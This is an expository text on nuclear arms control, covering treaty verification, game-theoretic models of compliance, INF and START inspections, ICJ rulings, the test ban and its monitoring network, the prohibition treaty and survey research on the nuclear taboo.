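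The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. The Krasnoyarsk case supports part of this. The United States kept to the ABM Treaty throughout, although a material breach would have entitled it to suspend the treaty. But it did publicise the violation and withhold something the Soviet leadership wanted. The Soviet Union still took six years from the radar's discovery to correct the violation. It did so under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to seek better relations, and a different Soviet leader might have finished the radar.

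### When it pays to comply

Game theory gives a condition under which two rivals will keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. Suppose that Norland and Sudria, the imaginary neighbours of the earlier examples, agree to limit their missiles. Every year, each state can comply or secretly arm. A state receives T if it arms while the other complies, R if both comply and P if both arm, where T > R > P. Each plans to comply until it catches the other cheating, and then to arm every year afterwards.

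Norland values next year's benefits somewhat less than this year's. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of benefit a year from now. It is low for a government that expects to lose power soon or doubts that the treaty will last. If Norland always complies, it receives R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats and Sudria finds out after a year, it receives T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

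δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2, the minimum discount factor is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. If Norland's discount factor is 0.6, compliance is worth 6/0.4 = 15 and cheating is worth 10 + (0.6 × 2)/0.4 = 13, so Norland complies.

Now let Sudria need two years to discover the cheating. Norland collects 10 twice before the punishment starts, so cheating is worth 10 + 6 + 1.8 = 17.8, and it cheats. In general, if detection takes n years, the condition becomes

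δ ≥ [(T − R)/(T − P)]^(1/n)

With the same payoffs, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two years, and to 0.84 if it takes four. The Krasnoyarsk radar had probably been under construction for about four years when the satellites found it. Increasing the prize, T, from 10 to 18 would raise Norland's minimum to 0.75 even with detection after one year.

Cooperation can last when the condition holds, but it is not guaranteed, because two states that each expect the other to arm will both arm. The condition also does not account for how badly the victim suffers before it responds. If a year of secret arming let Norland win a war outright, Sudria would have no chance to punish it. Baruch and Gromyko each saw this danger in the other's plan. The danger was smaller in the 1970s, when each superpower had thousands of warheads and a few hidden missiles would hardly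 have changed the balance.

### Why not inspect everything?

Quick detection can make cheating unprofitable, but rivals seldom open every base and factory to each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that an inspector looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are, how well they work and how to attack them. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

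Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, the state that might arm will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the value the agreement saves both sides compared with its collapse, and the watching side can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. τ has to be higher when G or λ is larger.

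Satellites and spies provide some level of τ without the watched state's help. If that is enough, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. If it is not, the watched state must raise τ by opening up, which may also improve the other side's prospects in a war or an arms race. The model therefore has a minimum level of openness that assures the watching side and a maximum that is safe for the watched side. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. If openness carried no such risk, the model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the watched state could safely accept inspections as thorough as the other side needed.

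The historical evidence fits this pattern fairly well. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, but the same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s, after Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes, it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what the inspectors learned. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964.

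Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, puts more weight on politics and argues that arms control helped the superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance. This explains why they wanted agreements at all, while the problem of inspection helps explain why they limited silos but not warheads.

### The INF Treaty as a test

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a good test of how arms limits can be checked, because satellites alone were not enough. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km. It was carried on a truck and could be hidden in a garage or a forest. In 1979 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer talks on limiting such weapons on both sides.

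In the first round of talks, from 1981 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that the inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radars and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans devised narrower inspections, and Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

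Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty's text, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, sets out several layers of verification.

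The INF Treaty required each side to list the number and location of its missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987 and to update the list every six months. Until they were destroyed, intermediate-range missiles could be only at declared sites or in transit between them. A transit could last no more than 25 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours after it ended. These rules made satellites more useful, since a photograph of a single missile in the wrong place would be evidence of a violation.

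Inspectors then checked the lists on the ground. In the summer of 1988 they visited the declared sites, 133 Soviet and 31 American, including bases in allied countries, to establish a baseline. They also watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that each base had closed. Each party could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. According to an official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the host had to bring a team of up to ten people to the chosen site within nine hours, and the visit could last 24 hours. Each side used all 60 of its short-notice inspections in the first three years. Inspectors reported what they found but did not rule on compliance. An official of the American inspection agency explained in the National Academies' *Challenges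 for the 1990s* that his teams sent their findings to Washington for judgement.

The United States kept inspectors permanently at the Votkinsk plant, near the Urals, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's. Up to 30 Americans lived outside the gates and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This method, called portal monitoring, lets inspectors check what leaves a factory without going inside. The Soviet Union did the same at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. To rule out SS-20s hidden at SS-25 bases, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at one of these bases within six hours and display the missiles to satellites.

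A closed missile canister could still conceal an SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors solved this by measuring neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, and some pass through the canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their readings differed. Inspectors set up a detector beside the canister and compared its readings with those from known missiles. They could identify the missile type without opening the canister or seeing how the warhead worked.

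The parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 846 as American and 1,846 as Soviet. In a speech published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American ambassador Steven Steiner said that the United States had carried out 540 inspections in thirteen years and the other parties 311. The fact sheet, issued five days earlier, gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other parties. Since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, the fact sheet probably lists the total as the American share by mistake.

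Inspections missed some missiles of a banned type, the SS-23. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty and had not mentioned during the negotiations. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites, a gap both sides had accepted to protect their secrets. A few dozen shorter-range missiles mattered little while each superpower still had thousands of other warheads, but the same gap would be much more dangerous in a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons.

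The INF Treaty broadly supports Coe and Vaynman's theory. Negotiators agreed to the treaty after finding inspections that revealed less, and they kept arguing over verification after settling the limits. But the Soviet military's secrets were much the same in 1987 as in 1983. The biggest change was in how Gorbachev's government judged the risk of exposing them. The theory can explain why that judgement mattered, but it would not have predicted the change. The theory also becomes hard to disprove if researchers infer how dangerous inspection seemed from whether leaders accepted it.

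### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, applied these methods to the long-range missiles and bombers that SALT had only capped. Each side had seven years to reduce its forces to 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of heavy SS-18 missiles, to 154. The counting rules favoured bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so actual arsenals could exceed 6,000 warheads.

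The treaty could permit mobile ICBMs, which the United States had wanted to ban in 1972, because inspectors could now watch the factories that made them and check them at their bases. Each side had to broadcast its missiles' telemetry unencrypted in almost all test flights and give the other side the recordings. Steiner said the inspection system was based largely on the one developed for the INF Treaty. A new commission took over handling disputes.

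The Soviet Union broke up before START I entered into force in December 1994, so Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on the Soviet obligations. All four sent inspectors to the United States, though Russians carried out most of the visits, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012). START inspectors could also count the warheads on a deployed missile, which neither satellites nor the INF teams had done. They chose a missile at a base, and the inspected country removed the nose cone out of their sight and covered the warheads. The inspectors then counted the shapes under the covers.

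## Attempts to outlaw nuclear testing and use, 1961 to 2026

SALT, the INF Treaty and START I limited the arsenals of two states but did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Governments without nuclear weapons wanted a general rule against using them, and later against testing them, that would also bind the states that had them. Most nuclear powers refused to sign one, so supporters of a ban turned to General Assembly votes, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and customary law, and finally wrote a treaty without the nuclear powers.

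### Resolution 1653 and the French tests

On 24 November 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1653 by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. It declared that a state using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and commit "a crime against mankind and civilization". The United States, Britain and France voted against it. The Soviet Union voted in favour, although it had exploded the largest bomb in history less than four weeks earlier. The resolution was not binding, so it placed no legal obligation on the Soviet Union. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments would attend a conference to sign a ban, but no such conference met until 2017.

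In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere over Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. Some of the fallout had reached both countries. France had never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the two governments had to rely on other rules, including customary law. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the judges ordered France, by 8 votes to 6, to avoid dropping fallout on the two countries while the cases were pending. France tested again that summer and in the summer of 1974.

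During 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and other French officials announced that that summer's atmospheric tests would be France's last. In December the court held, by 9 votes to 6, that these announcements bound France. A public statement can create a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The court concluded that Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted, so it had nothing left to decide. Four dissenting judges objected that the two countries had also wanted a ruling on whether such tests were lawful.

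France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests, but in 1995 it announced a new series of underground tests at Mururoa. New Zealand tried to reopen its case, and the court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests. Governments that later paused testing often called the pause "voluntary", which makes it harder to argue that they meant to bind themselves.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

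A UN body can ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion without any state's consent. Campaigners saw this as a way around the nuclear powers. Peace and Health Blog (2026) credits the idea to the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers', doctors' and peace organisations. The World Health Organization put a question to the court in 1993, but the judges declined to answer it because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's work. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The judges voted 13 to 1 to answer, and delivered their opinion on 8 July 1996. Their main findings, from the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* and the opinion itself, were as follows.

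| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No customary or treaty law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No customary or treaty law comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such | 11–3 |
| A nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it breaches the UN Charter's rules on force | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use must be compatible with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
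| The threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the court cannot decide the case of extreme self-defence | 7–7, carried by the president's casting vote |
| States must pursue in good faith, and conclude, negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

The states that wanted a ban argued that customary law already prohibited nuclear weapons. No state had used one since 1945, and the General Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use. The nuclear powers replied that they had held back because the circumstances for using the weapons had not arisen. They also cited their own practice. For decades they had publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons if someone attacked them or their allies, and many of those allies relied on the threat. The judges found that states disagreed too deeply about the meaning of non-use for it to establish *opinio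 juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice.

The International Court of Justice (1996) found that General Assembly resolutions did not establish a specific ban on nuclear weapons, because many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges thought Resolution 1653 was even slight evidence against the existence of such a ban, since the Assembly had derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules on warfare, which would have been unnecessary if a specific rule already existed. They drew a similar inference from regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the South Pacific. The court described the obstacle as a tension between a "nascent *opinio juris*" against the weapons and "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

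Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the three who voted against this finding, argued that if general rules already prohibited nuclear weapons in 1945, the nuclear powers would have to show that a later custom had released them. The opposition of most other states, he said, would have prevented such a custom from forming. This ingenious argument makes disagreement count against the nuclear powers, but it depends on the general rules having prohibited every use in 1945, which was the point in dispute.

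The judges then applied those general rules, which require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They found most uses of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in an almost empty region, might kill few civilians. The judges said they did not know enough to rule out such cases. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, they also could not "conclude definitively" whether use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which the survival of a state was at stake.

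The vote on this finding was 7–7 because one of the fifteen judges had died, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. The seven opponents had different reasons. Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought the court should have declared every use unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, thought it should have answered the question, while Shigeru Oda thought it should never have taken the case. Counting the first three with the seven who voted for the finding, ten of the fourteen judges considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. But the question the court left open covers the cases that matter most in practice, since governments usually justify nuclear weapons as a last resort for national survival.

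Campaigners sometimes overstate what the court decided. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* describes nuclear weapons as "generally illegal", but the court's opinion was about threatening and using them and did not prohibit owning them.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice went beyond the General Assembly's question by ruling on disarmament. Article VI of the NPT obliges the parties to negotiate, and the Court read it as also requiring them to reach a result. The Court did not clearly say whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the NPT, a question the Marshall Islands later asked it to decide.

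### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government filed cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate on disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent, so the cases against those six never began. The claims against India and Pakistan depended on customary law because, unlike Britain, they were not parties to the NPT.

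In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering disarmament. It can hear a case only if the two states already have a legal dispute when the applicant files it. The majority held that such a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech at a February 2014 conference in Nayarit, Mexico, which Britain did not attend. The Marshallese delegate said there that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal duties. The majority found this too general, since the speech named no state and did not say what any of them had done wrong.

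The vote was 9–7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8–8 in the British one, where the president's casting vote broke the tie. Judge James Crawford dissented, objecting that the court had not previously required a respondent to be aware of the dispute. The court had been more flexible in earlier cases, sometimes counting what the parties said to each other in court as evidence of a dispute.

The Marshall Islands might have met the new test by sending a diplomatic letter before filing. But in February 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT also took part. So although the Marshall Islands could have corrected the procedural fault that ended its first case, Britain would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over a second case against it alone.

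### A test ban that nine states keep out of force

A ban on testing looked easier to achieve than a ban on use. By the mid-1990s the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing, and the non-nuclear states made a test ban one of their conditions for extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", including underground explosions. The conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus and adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September.

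The Assembly could bypass a veto on the text, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in Annex 2 ratify it. These states took part in the conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted this requirement partly to draw in India, Pakistan and Israel. India saw it as coercion and refused to sign.

Nine of the 44 have not ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have only signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was restoring equality with the United States. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with 67 needed for approval. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of an American group that supports the treaty, counts 188 signatories in all.

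If the drafters had required about forty ratifications, the CTBT would probably have entered into force in 1999. It would still not have bound the United States, China or India, but the parties could have started inspecting one another. The entry rule therefore explains why the treaty has no legal force even among the states that want it, but not why the major hold-outs haven't ratified it, since any of them could have done so at any time.

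### A monitoring network without a treaty

The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, has been building its monitoring system although the treaty is not yet in force. Most of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are working. Seismometers record tremors in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors detect low-frequency waves in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which are the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's first test in 2006, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site about two weeks earlier.

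According to the CTBTO (2026), the system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Smaller explosions are harder to identify. Seismologists often estimate the magnitude *m* of an underground explosion in hard rock as

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes. An explosion of 500 tonnes has Y = 0.5 and a magnitude of about 4.2. A state can weaken the tremor by setting off the bomb in a large cavern, a method called decoupling. When the United States tried this with a 380-tonne explosion in a Mississippi salt cavern in 1966, the signal shrank by a factor of about 70. At that ratio, 500 tonnes would look like 7 tonnes, with a magnitude of only about 2.8. Many small earthquakes and mining blasts reach that size. The tester would still have to dig the cavern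 without anyone noticing and stop radioactive gas from leaking out.

The treaty addresses this problem through on-site inspections, in which inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for leaking gas, fresh drilling or aftershocks. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

### Threats and accusations, 2025 and 2026

In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for nuclear testing, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

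On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. China called the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The CTBTO first said that it had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. Eleven days later it added that its instruments had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in Daily Sabah that both events were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data alone could not show what caused them.

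The public evidence therefore neither proves nor disproves the accusation, since there would be little evidence whether China had conducted a decoupled test or no test at all. The United States may have unpublished intelligence, though it also had a motive to accuse China while considering tests of its own.

The two governments may not agree on what the treaty forbids, because it does not define an explosion. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, under which even a very small self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction breaks the ban. The Arms Control Association says all five NPT nuclear-weapon states share this interpretation, but Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told NPR that China and Russia may think small chain reactions are allowed. If he is right, a state could conduct very small tests and sincerely deny that it had broken the ban.

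Some of these doubts could be settled without bringing the treaty into force. The NNSA, the American agency that maintains the country's warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada that September to improve the detection of low-yield tests (NNSA 2026). The Trump administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026). Visits to test sites would give each side some of the information treaty inspections would have provided, but only as long as both found them useful.

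### Is the moratorium custom?

Since the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and by February 2026 the world had gone longer without a known nuclear test than at any time since 1945. Governments also describe not testing as a duty. In September 2016 the five NPT nuclear-weapon states declared that a test explosion would "defeat the object and purpose" of the CTBT. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) records that the Security Council noted this declaration in Resolution 2310, which forty-two states co-sponsored.

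Even the US accusation in 2026 that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test gives the rule against testing some support, because both states acted as if the rule mattered. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes DiNanno as saying that China concealed its test because it knew that testing would "violate test ban commitments". China denied testing and did not claim a right to test.

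A customary ban on nuclear testing is hard to prove, partly because a state that has signed the CTBT already has a duty not to defeat its purpose. Its restraint may reflect that duty and not a wider custom. The same problem defeated Denmark and the Netherlands in the *North Sea* cases. The best evidence of a custom would come from the nuclear-armed states that have not signed. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, but both describe their restraint as their own choice, and North Korea tested as recently as 2017.

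The second difficulty is that Russia and the United States have described restraint in testing as voluntary or conditional. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear-armed states to respect their "voluntary national moratoria" and said that Russia would respond in kind if another state tested. Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" also makes restraint conditional on what others do. States that believed the law prohibited testing would have less reason to speak this way.

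A customary ban that binds every state is therefore hard to establish. Signatories of the CTBT do have a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, but it is not secure. The United States could probably end its duty by sending a letter saying that it will not ratify the treaty. For states that have ratified, Article 18 applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and the CTBT has still not entered into force after thirty years.

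### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

After the NPT review conference failed in 2015, a large group of non-nuclear states decided to negotiate a complete ban without the nuclear powers. They worked under General Assembly rules, which allow a majority to decide, and adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

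The treaty prohibits its parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help anyone do what the treaty forbids or allow another state to station nuclear weapons on their territory. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that the treaty also requires parties to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land under their control. A nuclear-armed state may disarm before joining, or join with a plan to destroy its weapons by a deadline. The parties would still have to designate an authority to verify disarmament, because the treaty does not name one.

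No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They also said they would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018. The five were acting as persistent objectors, which would exempt them from any new customary ban.

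They may not need that exemption, because a general custom has probably not begun to form. Every state that possesses nuclear weapons opposes the treaty, and dozens of other countries that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out of it. Supporters reply that the states in range of a nuclear attack are as specially affected as those that could launch one. That is a good reason to count their views, but it does not produce the widespread and consistent practice that custom requires.

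The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The 75 parties agreed on a UN-managed programme that will match victims of nuclear testing with offers of help, but put off a trust fund to pay for assistance and clean-up. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that they also committed by consensus to dialogue with the nuclear-armed states and to challenging the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence.

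Forty-six other countries came as observers, which suggests interest beyond the membership. But the treaty had gained only two parties in almost two years, up from 73 in February 2025. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a new British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and to an expanded French compensation law as signs of the treaty's influence, though neither measure restricts weapons. The timing fits her claim, but veterans and residents near the test sites had been pressing both governments for decades.

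### Is there a nuclear taboo?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that states might refrain from using nuclear weapons because they think it wrong, even if no law forbids it. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use them against enemies that could not respond with nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam or in Iraq in 1991. In her account, moral revulsion against the weapons grew after 1945, spread through public protest and diplomacy, and gradually influenced officials' thinking. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to remove it. Since he did not share the revulsion, his complaint is good evidence that it already constrained the government.

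Practical concerns could also explain her cases. Nuclear weapons were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas in a jungle, and American officials worried about Soviet or Chinese reactions and about setting a precedent. Researchers can remove these concerns in an experiment and see whether people still refuse to use nuclear weapons.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans follow a strict taboo against using nuclear weapons. They gave respondents an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional attack's chance varied. When both had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred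 the nuclear attack. The share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional attack had a 70 per cent chance, and to 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. If most people followed a strict taboo, the conventional attack's chance of success should have made little difference.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested support for nuclear use at higher death tolls. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can continue the ground war and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill two million. In another version, conventional bombing would kill 100,000, and 67 per cent preferred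 it to the ground war. The 11-point difference between conventional and nuclear bombing at the same death toll suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, but it is small compared with the share of respondents willing to kill civilians by either method.

Later studies qualify this picture. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear use under some conditions, so the Americans were not unusual. But Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that support was lower when respondents read a vivid description of what a nuclear attack does to people. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reworked the Iran experiment and found that asking people to consider the laws of war also reduced their support for bombing civilians. Because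 a few extra sentences can change the answers so much, these surveys are a poor guide to what the same people would accept during a real crisis.

The public does not decide whether to launch, either. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Reid Pauly, 2018) examines Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises, and finds that they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This supports Tannenwald's view of elites, though it is hard to tell moral restraint from fear in a game where the other side may escalate. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against an unconditional public taboo, but much weaker evidence against her claim about governments.

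The ICJ faced much the same problem in 1996, since neither a survey nor decades of non-use can show that governments refrain out of legal duty. The nuclear powers still avoid saying that legal duty is their reason. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

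## Breach, withdrawal and expiry, 1991 to 2026

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. They checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre, and Iraq was secretly building enrichment plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared fuel, hoping to extract the uranium between two inspections.

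Other governments learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons work only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to give up any such work and admit inspectors. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base. In July the IAEA's board of governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

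Inspectors had always been able to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but they rarely knew where to look. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste stores, and every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of key equipment such as centrifuge parts.

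Inspectors can visit these places to resolve doubts, normally on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of any uranium particles the cloth picks up. These particles are too small to see and very hard to clean out of a building. The host may cover sensitive equipment, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

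The Additional Protocol does not give inspectors unlimited access to a country, and no state has to accept it. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it.

### South Africa and the 1995 extension

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, brought the country into the NPT in July 1991 and told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. To confirm that nothing was left, inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the stock of enriched uranium, and they eventually accepted South Africa's account. The treaty probably did not cause the decision to disarm, since the wars on South Africa's borders were ending and white minority rule was about to end. But it gave the government a way to prove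 that it had disarmed.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined the NPT as non-nuclear states and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, which gives other governments reason to doubt such assurances.

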